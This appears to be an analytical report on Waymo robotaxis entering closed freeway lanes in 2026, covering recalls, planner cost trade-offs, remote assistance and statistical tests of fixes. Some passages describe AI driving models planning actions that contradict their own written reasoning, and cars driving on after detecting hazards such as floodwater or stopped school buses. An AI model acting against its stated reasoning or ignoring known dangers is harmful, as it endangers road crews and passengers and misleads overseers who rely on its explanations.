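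The scene around the cones often shows whether a lane is closed. Cones may also mark a closed shoulder, divide two open lanes or stand in a parking lot, so Ghosh and colleagues don't count every scene with a cone as a work zone. When searching other image collections, they required at least three roadwork objects of two different types that together filled a tenth of the picture. This rule worked fairly well for finding photographs of work zones, but a line of cones alone on a freeway could fail it. An arrow board or a "lane closed" sign would make a closure much clearer, but a car that joins the freeway beyond the taper may have missed both.

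Sahu and colleagues avoid the separate grouping step by training a model to predict the edges of the work zone and possible driving paths directly from sensor data. On 211 simulated routes, its driving score was 63.0 out of 100 with a camera and 64.4 with a camera and lidar, compared with 59.3 for an earlier camera-based model. The score measures the whole drive rather than how often the model recognized closures, but it shows that work zones remained difficult even in simulation.

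### Vision-language models in work zones

Vision-language models could help because they can interpret signs, cones and vehicles as parts of one scene. Waymo uses such a model for rare situations, but the tests described here used other models.

Liao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning*, asked several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, to plan paths through scenes from the ROADWork dataset. The models failed in 68 percent of cases, for example because they overreacted to signs or were misled by rows of cones on a sidewalk. A path counted as a failure if it was too far from the human driver's path, as measured in the image, so some failures may have been reasonable alternatives. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

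*WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that such models could detect cones and barriers but based their decisions on more familiar features, such as lane markings. The painted lines in a closed freeway lane usually still show an ordinary lane, so a model that relies on them would tend to keep driving. Training a model on explanations that linked the roadwork to the right driving decision reduced its average path error by 9 percent.

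Liu and colleagues tested recognition more directly by training a model to identify which side of the road a work zone occupies. When the model picked a side, it matched a human description 92.7 percent of the time. It picked the wrong side in 5.2 percent of all the scenes tested, which implies that its output was "none or both" in nearly three scenes out of ten. The researchers regard those outputs as cautious, because their system then skips one of its safety checks. But a car heading toward a coned-off lane might need that check.

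Even when the model identified the closed side correctly, its path was not always safe. Of the paths the model generated itself, 2.25 percent ended on the closed side. The full system instead uses the model to choose among 120 paths generated by other software, then checks the choice. This reduced the share to 0.69 percent. In the 137 scenes where continuing straight ahead would have meant hitting something, entering the work space or crossing the line of cones, the full system's chosen path still did one of these things 24.1 percent of the time, compared with 34.3 percent without the language model.

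On a workstation graphics processor, the model needed 0.71 seconds to describe the closure and about 3.1 seconds to finish its answer. A car at 65 miles per hour would travel 68 feet in the first case and 294 feet in the second, more than two 130-foot gaps. The rest of the system could choose a path before the answer arrived, but it would do so without the model's interpretation of the scene.

In a related problem, newer models often plan actions that contradict their own written reasoning. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash on rare driving scenes, including road closures and construction zones. In one example, a model wrote that the right side of its lane was closed ahead and that it should slow down and steer left, but its planned path went straight on at the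 same speed. Depending on the model, at least one planned action contradicted the written reasoning in 50 to 97 percent of scenes. When the two disagreed, the reasoning was usually right. These figures cover all the rare scenes, not just roadworks, but they suggest that a model's correct description of a closure is weak evidence that it would stay out of the closed lane.

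## Why might a car drive into a closed lane and keep going?

A driverless car can detect a line of cones and still drive through it, because detecting a closure and choosing a path are separate steps. The software compares several possible paths and picks the one with the lowest penalty. If the penalty for entering a closed lane is too small, or the software hasn't identified the closure with high confidence, the car may drive between the cones rather than brake behind a slow vehicle.

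### How a planner scores paths

In a common design, the planning software, or planner, generates many candidate paths for the next few seconds, scores them, follows the best one and starts again a fraction of a second later. Each score is the sum of penalties for collision risk, broken traffic rules, lost progress toward the destination, and uncomfortable braking or steering. The penalties are weighted, and the weights determine, for example, how sharply the car will brake or steer to avoid a small risk of collision.

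A lane closure complicates the score because the car often can't be sure that the lane is closed. One way to handle this is to multiply the penalty for entering a closed lane by the estimated probability that this particular lane is closed. The total cost of a path is then:

collision risk + discomfort + lost progress + (probability of closure × closed-lane penalty)

Waymo has not published its planner's weights, and its system may not use a simple sum like this one. The large model it described in 2025 generates a path directly, so the balance between braking and crossing a line of cones may come partly from training examples rather than from numbers an engineer chose. The model still has to weigh one danger against another, and the sum makes it easier to see how that can go wrong.

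### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a car is traveling at 65 miles per hour with a line of cones on its right, marking a closed lane. A truck going 45 starts to merge into the car's lane from the left, just ahead. The planner scores three paths. The scores are invented, and lower is better.

| Path | Collision risk | Discomfort | Lost progress | Total before the closed-lane penalty |
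|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard and stay in the lane | 10 | 15 | 5 | 30 |
| Stay in the lane and brake gently | 45 | 3 | 2 | 50 |
| Move through a gap in the cones | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Hard braking carries some collision risk because of the traffic behind. Gentle braking is worse because it leaves the car too close to the truck. The closed lane looks empty, so the path through the cones has by far the lowest penalty score before the closed-lane penalty is added. Only a closed-lane penalty of more than 22 points can rule that path out.

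| Closed-lane penalty | Estimated probability of closure | Points added | Total for the path through the cones | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90 | 98 | Brakes hard |
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 28 | Enters the closed lane |
| 20 | 100% | 20 | 28 | Enters the closed lane |
| 40 | 50% | 20 | 28 | Enters the closed lane |

With a penalty of 100 and a 20 percent estimated probability that the lane is closed, the penalty is adequate but the car has largely failed to recognize the closure. With a penalty of 20, the car enters even though it is certain that the lane is closed. In the last row, both the penalty and the car's confidence are moderate, and neither number would look alarming by itself.

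Waymo acknowledged both wrong priorities and missed closures in its June recall filing with NHTSA. The example suggests why the two can be hard to tell apart. The car follows the same path in all three failures, so an engineer would need the system's internal estimates to distinguish them.

This kind of trade-off may have arisen during Elliot Slade's ride in May. The Washington Times quotes him as saying the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". The coned-off lane may have been the emptiest road in view there.

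A closed lane can look empty and still be dangerous, however. A path that covers five seconds at 65 miles per hour is about 145 meters long, so a crew working 300 meters down the lane adds nothing to that path's collision risk. The closed-lane penalty therefore has to account for dangers that the planner can't yet measure.

A very large penalty would make the car brake too readily. With a penalty of 1,000, the car in the example would brake hard rather than move over whenever it estimated the chance of a closure at above 2.2 percent. A few stray cones on the shoulder might be enough to make it brake sharply in fast traffic to avoid a lane it could have used safely. An absolute ban on closed lanes has the same problem, because the software still needs a rule for how confident it must be that a lane is closed before the ban applies.

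### Two recalls over similar decisions

The fault behind Waymo's December 2025 school-bus recall is a documented case of one goal wrongly overriding another. Waymo had designed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car waited for a stopped school bus, its software could determine that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car could then drive on to clear the way. In the first known case, the car slowed to 5 miles per hour, then drove past the extended stop arm. Waymo told NHTSA that it knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault. The remedy gave priority to staying stopped for the bus.

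The feature that avoided blocking other vehicles already existed, but the fault appeared only after an August 2025 software release changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. The same thing could happen in the invented example. Suppose the closed-lane penalty is 100 and the car estimates a 30 percent chance of a closure. The path through the cones then has a total penalty of 38, so the car brakes hard instead, for a total of 30. If new prediction software raises the collision risk of hard braking from 10 to 25, the total for braking rises to 45 and the car goes through the cones, even though the closed-lane penalty hasn't changed. A balance that works in one release therefore needs retesting in the next, even if the changes seem unrelated to work zones.

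A Waymo can also detect a hazard and keep going. In April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo on a flooded road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo said the defect meant that a car "may slow but not stop" on faster roads. This is stronger evidence of a bad decision than anything public about the freeway incursions, because Waymo said the car had detected the hazard. It also shows that slowing down may not be enough, which matters because the June freeway remedy included reducing speed in suspected work zones.

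### Why the car might stay in the lane

The planner keeps choosing new paths after the car has passed the cones, so a 20-second incursion involves many decisions to continue. Once the car is in the closed lane, returning to an open one means crossing the cones again and merging with fast traffic, while the lane ahead may still be clear.

A poorly designed penalty can make this worse. If it applies only when a path crosses the line of cones, then once the car is in the closed lane, continuing adds no penalty but leaving adds a second one. A better design would add a penalty for every second spent in the closed lane, with a larger penalty at higher speeds. It isn't publicly known whether Waymo's software had this flaw.

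If the system classed the lane as open, continuing would be normal driving, and so would speeding up in a clear lane after a difficult merge. Slade's car sped up once it was past the cones, but that is consistent with either explanation.

### Why speed matters so much

The distance a car needs to stop is its speed squared, divided by twice its rate of braking. At 65 miles per hour (29 meters per second), a car under firm but ordinary braking, which slows it by 3 meters per second every second (3 m/s²), needs about 140 meters. At 6 m/s², hard enough to throw passengers against their seat belts, it needs about 70 meters.

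| Speed | Stopping distance at 3 m/s² | Stopping distance at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 65 mph (29 m/s) | 140 m | 70 m |
| 45 mph (20 m/s) | 67 m | 34 m |
| 25 mph (11 m/s) | 21 m | 10 m |

These distances don't include any delay before the brakes act, and each second of delay at 65 miles per hour adds 29 meters. If a worker steps out from behind a truck 100 meters ahead, a car at that speed that reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s² will stop with less than a meter to spare. If it brakes at 3 m/s², it will still be going about 35 miles per hour when it reaches the worker, even with no delay. From 25 miles per hour, braking at 3 m/s² would stop it in about 32 meters, including a one-second delay.

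When Waymo opened its freeway rides to the public, Mykel Kochenderfer, director of the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory, warned that errors can have more serious consequences on freeways because speeds are higher (*Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways*, International Business Times UK).

A car can't stop whenever it is unsure, because stopping in a live freeway lane is also dangerous. Suppose a Waymo brakes at 6 m/s² from 65 miles per hour, and a human driver follows two seconds, or 58 meters, behind. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 4 m/s², the driver needs about 149 meters to stop but has only about 128, and so hits the Waymo. Waymo was therefore right to make avoiding other freeway hazards a high priority for its cars.

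### What a car should do once inside

The car should first slow down until it can stop within the stretch of lane it can see is clear. Slowing down is usually safer in a closed lane than in an open one because there should be no fast traffic behind. But three Waymos entered the same closure near Burlingame in November, and if they were close together, one that stopped could have had another coming up behind it.

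The car then needs a way out or a place to stop. To rejoin traffic through a gap in the cones, a car doing 15 miles per hour would have to enter a lane where others are doing 65, or build up speed beside the road crew first. Unless there is an exit or a long gap in traffic, stopping is probably better. The buffer is a safer place to stop than the work space, but a car parked there takes up room that the next stray vehicle may need, so somebody has to move it promptly.

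Instructions from workers and police should override the car's planned path. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan uses the traffic break on Interstate 280 to argue that this is hard to reduce to a fixed rule. When he first encountered a traffic break in California, he didn't know what it was, but he slowed down because an officer swerving in front of him clearly didn't want to be passed.

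Hogan thinks Waymos are good enough at avoiding collisions that the attempt to pass probably wouldn't have ended badly. But he still thinks it's dangerous for a car to drive down a road that workers or police believe they have effectively closed. He also says a car may have trouble obeying traffic directions. It may lose sight of the person giving them, that person may not be a police officer, or an officer may send it toward a freeway it isn't allowed to use.

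### When the car calls for help

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies in February 2026 how their remote staff assist driverless vehicles. Gerardo Interiano replied for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, replied the same day.

In Waymo's reply, McNamara wrote that remote staff do not monitor the cars for problems, and that the automated driving system (ADS) can reject their advice. A car may send a request for context in an ambiguous situation even when it could confidently proceed alone, and it usually resolves the question before anyone answers. McNamara also wrote that these requests are not designed to help a car avoid a collision in real time.

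If the ADS has classified a closed lane as open, nothing prompts it to request help, and under the arrangement Waymo described in February, nobody would be watching to notice the mistake. Waymo has not explained whether, since the June remedy, staff receive alerts about problems the ADS has not detected, for example when the car's position matches a known closure.

Even when a car does request advice, the answer may come late. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way network delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centers and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 7 meters in 250 milliseconds. The full wait for advice is longer, averaging "a matter of seconds" according to Waymo's letter. In five seconds, the car would travel 145 meters. Markey had also asked for worst-case delays, but Waymo gave only medians and this imprecise average.

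In February, about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. By November the fleet had grown to 4,488. Requests go to whoever is free and has the right training, so nobody is responsible for a fixed group of cars. A US-based Event Response Team handles the harder cases, including collisions and contact with police. Waymo keeps the frequency of requests and its detailed fallback procedures confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether the staffing is adequate for a busy night of freeway closures.

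Human advice can also be wrong, as it was in Chandler in 2021. Every company assured Senator Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office responded that a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of an incident involving a Waymo casts doubt on this claim. In his report, Markey also argues that a car with nobody at the wheel needs much stricter remote-assistance safeguards than one with a human backup.

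Waymo says that a car that loses its connection to remote staff can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. The company says its cars are also meant to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not a person confirms the crash.

If a Waymo car stops partly in the lane next to a freeway shoulder, a trained member of the company's response team can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles per hour, at a fixed steering angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February, Waymo had never used this tool outside training. It could help clear an open lane, but it would be a poor way to leave a work zone, since a car at that speed takes almost six minutes to travel 1,000 feet.

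Sometimes people at the scene have to move the car. During an outage in San Francisco, first responders disengaged the automated system and moved two Waymos by hand. A road crew might have to do the same if a car stopped safely in its lane but couldn't find a way out.

### How other companies handle closures

Aurora's arrangement is similar to Waymo's. Its remote staff can advise a truck but can't steer, brake or accelerate it, and Interiano gives an "unusual road closure" as an example of when a truck might need their judgment. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to make a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. Under Aurora's safety requirements, a missing reply should not affect the truck's safety, which is sensible for a vehicle traveling 29 meters per second.

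Aurora's system has the same main weakness as Waymo's, because Aurora's staff also wait for the truck to request help. Aurora did not tell Markey how often its trucks request help, how long the replies take, or how the trucks recognize and drive through work zones. Its letter therefore isn't evidence that Aurora has solved the problem Waymo's cars had.

May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, described a stricter use of remote staff in its own reply. Its remote staff can approve a driving choice that the vehicle proposes when that choice would take it outside its pre-approved behavior. On a freeway, a similar rule could forbid a car to cross a line of cones until a person approved. The car would have to slow down or stay in its lane while it waited, and it would still need to recognize the cones as a boundary before it could request approval.

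## Were the autumn failures the same fault as the spring ones?

The cars that entered coned-off lanes in autumn 2026 probably had the same fault as those that did so in May, which would mean the June software update had not fully corrected it. The failures at the closed ramps in Phoenix and during the traffic break on Interstate 280 may have had separate causes, because each situation required the cars to understand something different. Waymo has not published the evidence that would settle the question, such as which software each car was running.

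### The two freeway recalls

| | Spring recall, 26E035 | Autumn recall, 26E086 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of closure | Ramps closed by signs; lanes closed by cones | Freeway lanes; cones marked the closure in the last three of 11 entries |
| Stated defect | Cars "may enter and drive at speed" in work zones | "Improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes |
| Stated reason | Wrong priority for other hazards, failure to recognize the zone, or both | No separate reason reported |
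| ADS generations | Fifth | Fifth and sixth |
| Vehicles | 3,871 | 4,488 |
| Remedy | New software in every driverless car by June 29, plus operational changes | In development; cars stay off freeways in the meantime |

The two defects look almost identical from outside the car. In June, NHTSA summarized the first as software that could let a car enter a closed freeway work zone and continue driving. In November, Waymo described the second as one in which a car might "inadvertently enter and continue driving" in a closed lane, according to The Machine Record.

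In June, Waymo said its cars might have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The part of the November description that Wilkins quotes doesn't mention other hazards, so the June update may have corrected the priorities but left the cars poor at recognizing closures. But "failing to avoid" could also describe a car that recognized a closure and entered anyway.

Waymo also wrote about work zones in June but about closed lanes in November. A closed lane can run for hundreds of feet with no workers or machines in sight. If the June software relied on detecting several indications of roadwork together, it might have missed a closed lane marked only by cones. Waymo has not said whether this happened.

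The cars' speeds in the autumn would be a useful clue, because the June software was supposed to slow a car that detected a possible work zone. A car that slowed after passing the cones had probably detected a problem, while one that held freeway speed had probably classed the lane as open. Waymo has not published these speeds.

The fifth-generation cars had received the June recall's remedy and still entered closed lanes in the autumn, so the remedy was not enough to keep them out. The recall did not cover the sixth-generation cars, so an incursion by one of them doesn't directly show that the remedy failed.

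Claims Journal reports that on November 6 Waymo completed its update for the separate recall on manual traffic control. Waymo gave the same date for its update to reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes. If both changes were in one software release, the cars in the last three entries, which entered closed lanes on November 9, already had it.

### Four explanations for the new incursions

The simplest explanation is that the June remedy was incomplete, and no public evidence counts against this. Waymo had promised only to improve its cars' recognition of work zones. The May and November incursions were also very similar. In both months cars entered coned-off lanes, and Elliot Slade's ride in May was on US 101, the same freeway as the Burlingame closure.

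The remedy may instead have worked for the layouts Waymo knew about but not for new ones. Public accounts of the autumn incursions mention only closed lanes, so Waymo's new measures for planned ramp closures may have succeeded. But coned-off lanes were already a familiar kind of closure by November, so anything new about the layouts would have to be a finer detail, such as the spacing of the cones, the lighting, or an entrance ramp that joined the freeway beyond the taper. Three cars failing at one site would be consistent with such a detail.

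A later software release could also have undone part of the June remedy. In the July version of its filing with NHTSA, Waymo said its production vehicles "receive the latest software release", so by October they were probably running a newer version than the one installed in June. Waymo's school bus fault, which appeared only after a software release in August 2025, shows that a new release can introduce a fault.

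Waymo's response in November is modest evidence against this explanation. If a single release had caused the freeway incursions, Waymo might have been able to restore the earlier behavior fairly quickly. In the school bus case, its engineers identified the faulty behavior in October 2025 and began installing a correction on November 5 of that year. For the freeway incursions, Waymo first tried to reduce the cars' exposure to closures, and it still had no final remedy on November 19. However, an earlier version may have had other faults that Waymo didn't want to bring back.

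The fourth explanation is that the cars drove more on freeways and met more closures. This can't be the whole explanation, because more driving can only expose a fault that already exists. But it could explain why the number of incursions didn't clearly fall even if the remedy helped. There were 13 in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18 and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. If the cars met equally many closures per day in both periods, the risk at each closure fell by only a fifth. If they met three times as many per day in the autumn, it fell by almost three-quarters.

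By autumn, Waymo had added Austin to its freeway markets and had also added sixth-generation cars. The autumn recall covered 16 percent more vehicles than the earlier one, but that is a poor measure of how many freeway trips the cars made. Most likely, the first fix was incomplete and the cars were driving more, though a faulty later release is also possible.

### What evidence would separate the explanations

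Waymo's engineers could test three of the explanations by replaying the cars' sensor recordings in simulation. They would run the recordings from the spring and autumn closures through the June software, then run the autumn recordings through the software the cars had at the time.

| Result of the replay | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| The June software still enters some of the spring closures | The remedy was incomplete |
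| The June software avoids the spring closures but enters the autumn ones | The remedy did not cover new layouts |
| The June software avoids the autumn closures, but the later software enters them | A later release undid part of the remedy |

A replay becomes less reliable once the simulated car chooses a different path, because the recorded traffic can't react to it. The replay would still show how the software interpreted the cones and which path it chose at the decisive moment. To test the effect of more driving, Waymo would also need to count how many closed lanes its cars encountered in each period, including those they handled correctly.

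NHTSA has already asked Waymo for most of the same kinds of evidence about another fault, passing stopped school buses. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked how many times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus and which version of the driving system it had during each incident. It also asked for video starting at least 30 seconds before each possible violation, synchronized with the system's planned paths and its predictions for other road users. Where that did not explain the car's behavior, Waymo had to add views of what the system perceived.

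The agency also asked for every relevant design change since March 2020 and any planned for the next 120 days. A similar list for the freeway incursions would show whether Waymo changed anything relevant between the June remedy and October 1.

Very little of the equivalent freeway evidence is public. The known facts are the number of incursions, their dates or date range, the generations involved, and that cones were used on November 9. Waymo has not published the software versions, the planned paths, the number of closures the cars encountered, or the layouts of the first eight autumn closures. NHTSA does not appear to have opened a review of the freeway remedy like the one it opened for school buses.

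### The case for one weakness, and for several

In Phoenix, in the coned-off lanes and on Interstate 280, a car treated a road as open when a temporary instruction had closed it. The road may have looked clear, and the map and painted lines would have indicated normal driving. An automated driving system that gives too little weight to temporary instructions could fail in all three places. The autumn incursions involved two generations of hardware, which also suggests a cause in the shared software.

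The failures involved quite different tasks. At the Phoenix ramps, the car had to read a sign and connect it to the correct ramp. In the coned-off lanes, it had to see separate cones as one boundary, and on Interstate 280 it had to interpret a patrol car's movements. A car could get better at reading signs, or handle cones perfectly, and still not understand why a police car was weaving during a traffic break.

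Waymo's own explanations fit several faults better, since it gave wrong priorities as a possible cause in the Bay Area but not in Phoenix.

The June remedy would probably not have helped on Interstate 280 either. Its improved response to emergency vehicles applied only when the car detected a possible work zone, and the traffic break had no cones to suggest one. The incident is therefore evidence that this part of the remedy was too narrow to cover a traffic break, not that it failed.

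Waymo also treats hand signals as a separate problem from closed lanes. Claims Journal reports that the manual traffic control recall followed a collision. A Waymo had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. This suggests that the car had trouble remembering or correctly interpreting an instruction after losing sight of the officer, which is a different fault from missing a line of cones.

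If a single weakness in how the ADS treats temporary instructions caused all the failures, then when Waymo improves the cars' handling of coned-off lanes, they should also get better at closed ramps and traffic breaks without specific training on them. Until someone publishes such a result, it is more reasonable to assume several faults, though the May and November lane incursions are similar enough to count as one fault.

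### The school bus recall

Waymo's school bus recall, 25E084, is the clearest other case of failures continuing after a fix. It covered 3,067 fifth-generation systems. The faulty software reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, and the first known incident followed on September 22. Nobody had issued a citation for that incident; Waymo found it through its own monitoring. The company told NHTSA that its engineers then noticed its cars passing buses with their stop arms out more often.

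On October 30, Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved a correction outside the normal release schedule. All the affected cars had it by November 17. Before deciding on a recall in December, the company's Safety Board also considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally in Austin, Texas. The city's school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district asked Waymo to stop operating on school-day mornings and afternoons, when students were using the buses.

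One of those violations had a cause other than the recalled defect. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, an empty Waymo stopped for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

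The recalled software made cars drive on when it wrongly classified them as blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. In the January incident, the ADS was uncertain about the signals, and a person gave it the wrong answer. Completely fixing the first fault would not have prevented the second. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus in the January incident.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which reviews whether a remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction.

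The correction may still have made a difference. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fleet was fully corrected, and almost a year passed between then and the query, so most incidents could fall in the longer period even if the rate was much lower. The agency's total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't work out the rate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If so, its later changes may have helped, though a car can pass a bus without being cited.

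The school bus case resembles the freeway recalls but differs from them in two ways. Waymo identified the software release that caused the original school bus fault, but it has not named a release or a detailed cause for the freeway incursions. Also, a car already waiting behind a stopped bus can usually stay there safely if its software cannot determine whether to proceed. On a freeway, stopping can itself cause a crash, so a remedy that only made the car more cautious would be harder to use.

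### The flooded road recall

Recall 26E026 covered 3,791 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. On April 20, 2026, a car slowed for floodwater but drove on. The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if there was a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It told NHTSA in May that it was still developing a final remedy.

Those restrictions did not end the problem, and a month later Waymo suspended all service in four cities. In November, it again moved from a selective restriction to a much broader one. It first tried to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes, then stopped all driverless freeway rides.

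The first measure in the flood recall restricted the cars' operational domain and did not change how they responded to deep water, so the later trouble is not an example of a failed software remedy. It shows only that the restriction was too narrow or that Waymo could not predict the flooding well enough. That first measure resembles the April freeway measures in Phoenix more than the June software update.

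The car's task was also different. It had to judge whether it could physically get through the water, and it made the wrong decision after it had already detected the danger. A closed freeway lane may be drivable, and Waymo has not publicly established whether its cars recognized the closures. A forecast of heavy rain can also justify keeping cars away from a whole area for a few hours, but a weather forecast can't warn of a crew closing one freeway lane on a dry night.

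## How much driving would show that a fix works?

Waymo's cars would have to drive on freeways for about 139 days without entering a closed lane to show that a fix had cut incursions to a tenth of their October 2026 rate. That assumes they meet as many closures each day as they did in October. Counting closures instead of days would be more reliable, and simulation and staged closures could shorten the wait.

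### The rule of three

A fleet that goes a month without an incursion may have a good fix, or it may have been lucky. How much luck it needed depends on the underlying rate. If incursions happen independently of one another at a steady rate of r per day, the probability of seeing none in n days is:

e^(−r × n), where e is about 2.718

By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce such a quiet period less than 5 percent of the time. The probability falls to 5 percent when r × n reaches 2.996, or about 3, so the highest plausible rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and the result is a 95 percent upper limit. After 30 days without an incursion, the limit is 3/30, or one incursion every ten days. Exposure can also be measured in miles or encounters with closures.

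*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the research organization RAND, applied this argument to driverless cars. It treated each mile as a trial that the car passes with probability R. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the car is at least that reliable is 1 − R^n, which for rare failures gives almost the same answer as 3/n. US crashes were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of nonstop driving at an average of 25 miles per hour.

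Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety as measured by deaths. A fix for incursions is easier to test because incursions were much more frequent in autumn 2026 than fatal crashes are.

### How long Waymo would need

Eight incursions in the 37 days from October 1 to November 6 is about 0.22 a day. The table uses that rate and assumes that exposure stays the same.

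| What the driving should show | Highest daily rate allowed | Days needed without an incursion |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is lower than in October | 0.216 | 14 |
| The rate is less than half | 0.108 | 28 |
| The rate is less than a tenth | 0.0216 | 139 |
| The rate is less than a hundredth | 0.00216 | 1,388 |

It takes much less driving to show that a fix is useless than to show that it works. If the fix hadn't changed the rate of incursions, the first one would come after about five days on average. But this test would put road crews at risk, which is a good reason to look for other evidence first.

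The October rate is uncertain because it is based on only eight failures. The true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.09 to 0.43 a day. Showing a tenfold cut would take 321 days at the low end of that range and 70 days at the high end. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, estimating a rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 failures. At the October rate, Waymo's cars would take well over a year to enter that many closed lanes, and a more precise estimate would not justify letting that happen.

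A single incursion during the test would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, but it wouldn't prove that the fix had failed. A test that allowed one incursion would need 219 days to show a tenfold cut, and a test that allowed two would need 291.

The 139-day test would also often fail good fixes. If a fix cut the rate to a tenth, the cars would still average three incursions in 139 days and have only a 5 percent chance of avoiding one entirely. Even a fix that cut the rate fiftyfold would pass only 55 percent of the time. The 219-day test would pass that fix 75 percent of the time, so a regulator might reasonably prefer it. The regulator would have to choose the rule beforehand, because extending a test each time a car fails makes it easier for a bad fix to pass.

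A test's power is its chance of detecting a real improvement. *Driving to safety*, the journal version of Kalra and Paddock's study (2016), gives an example in which driverless cars cause 20 percent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Even after about 5 billion miles, a test would have only a 50 percent chance of confirming the difference.

### The summer of 2026 as a test

Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on June 25, 98 days before the autumn count starts on October 1. Public sources don't establish that those days were free of incursions. Waymo submitted the July version of its recall report to NHTSA only a week into the period, and Wilkins's and Rivers's accounts of the November filing begin with October.

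If there were no incursions in 98 days, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 3/98, or about 0.03 a day. The rate from October 1 to November 6 was seven times that, which bad luck is unlikely to explain. At 0.03 a day, Waymo would have expected about one incursion in those 37 days. If incursions were independent, eight or more would occur in only about one such period in 40,000.

More likely, the limit applied to the summer's driving, and conditions had changed by autumn. Public freeway rides resumed only on July 29, and then gradually. Counting only the 64 days from that date raises the limit to 0.047 a day, still less than a quarter of the autumn rate.

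Greater exposure could explain the whole gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cars met 10 closed lanes a day in the summer and 70 a day in the autumn:

| | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 98 | 37 |
| Closed lanes met | 980 | 2,590 |
| Incursions | 0 (assumed) | 8 |
| Incursions per closed lane met | Upper limit of 0.31% | 0.31% |

In this example the cars are no worse at handling closures in autumn than the summer record allowed. They simply meet more of them.

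The closures may have changed too. Crews in Austin, a newly added freeway market, may set out their equipment differently, and Ghosh and colleagues found that detectors can do worse in unfamiliar cities. Roadworks also vary with the season, as agencies may try to finish some jobs before winter. Even at the same San Francisco closure, a car arriving at 7:30 p.m. would have daylight in July but not in late October.

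The sixth-generation cars and any new software releases are harder to account for. Days without an incident under one release are evidence about the next only if nothing relevant has changed. Strictly, the count should restart with every release, but a company that updates its software often might then never reach 139 days. A reasonable compromise is to continue the count only if the new release passes a fixed set of simulated closure tests.

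### Three cars at one closure

The rule of three assumes that incursions are independent, and the three on November 9 almost certainly weren't. The cars appear to have entered the same closure near Burlingame, so whatever misled the first was probably still there for the others. If incursions were independent, a day with three or more would happen about once in 700 days at the October rate.

The spring incursions were clustered too. Waymo's two freeway recall filings list at least 24 incursions in 2026, and 15 of them happened on three days: April 19, May 18 and November 9. They list none for four weeks between April 19 and May 18. Waymo had restricted freeway driving in Phoenix for part of that time, but when incursions come in groups, long quiet periods also happen by chance.

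Clustering therefore makes a quiet period weaker evidence that a fix works. Suppose the eight incursions before November 7 happened at four closures, with two cars entering each. That would be only four independent events in 37 days. Showing a tenfold cut in the number of closures that cars enter would then take 278 days instead of 139. Outsiders can't tell whether the incursions were clustered.

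### Counting encounters with closures

A better unit of exposure is the encounter, meaning one car reaching one closure that it could have entered. If 60 Waymos reached the Burlingame closure and three entered it, the failure rate there would be 5 percent. If only those three reached it, the rate would be 100 percent. The number of incursions per day would be the same in both cases. Miles are little better, because they include stretches of freeway with no closed lane to enter.

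The count should record the number of separate closures and how many cars encountered each one. If 3,000 cars each passed a different closure without entering it, the upper limit on the incursion rate would be one per 1,000 encounters. If the same 3,000 encounters took place at 30 closures, the cars would have faced only 30 layouts, and the cautious conclusion would be that fewer than about one closure in ten has a layout that lets cars in.

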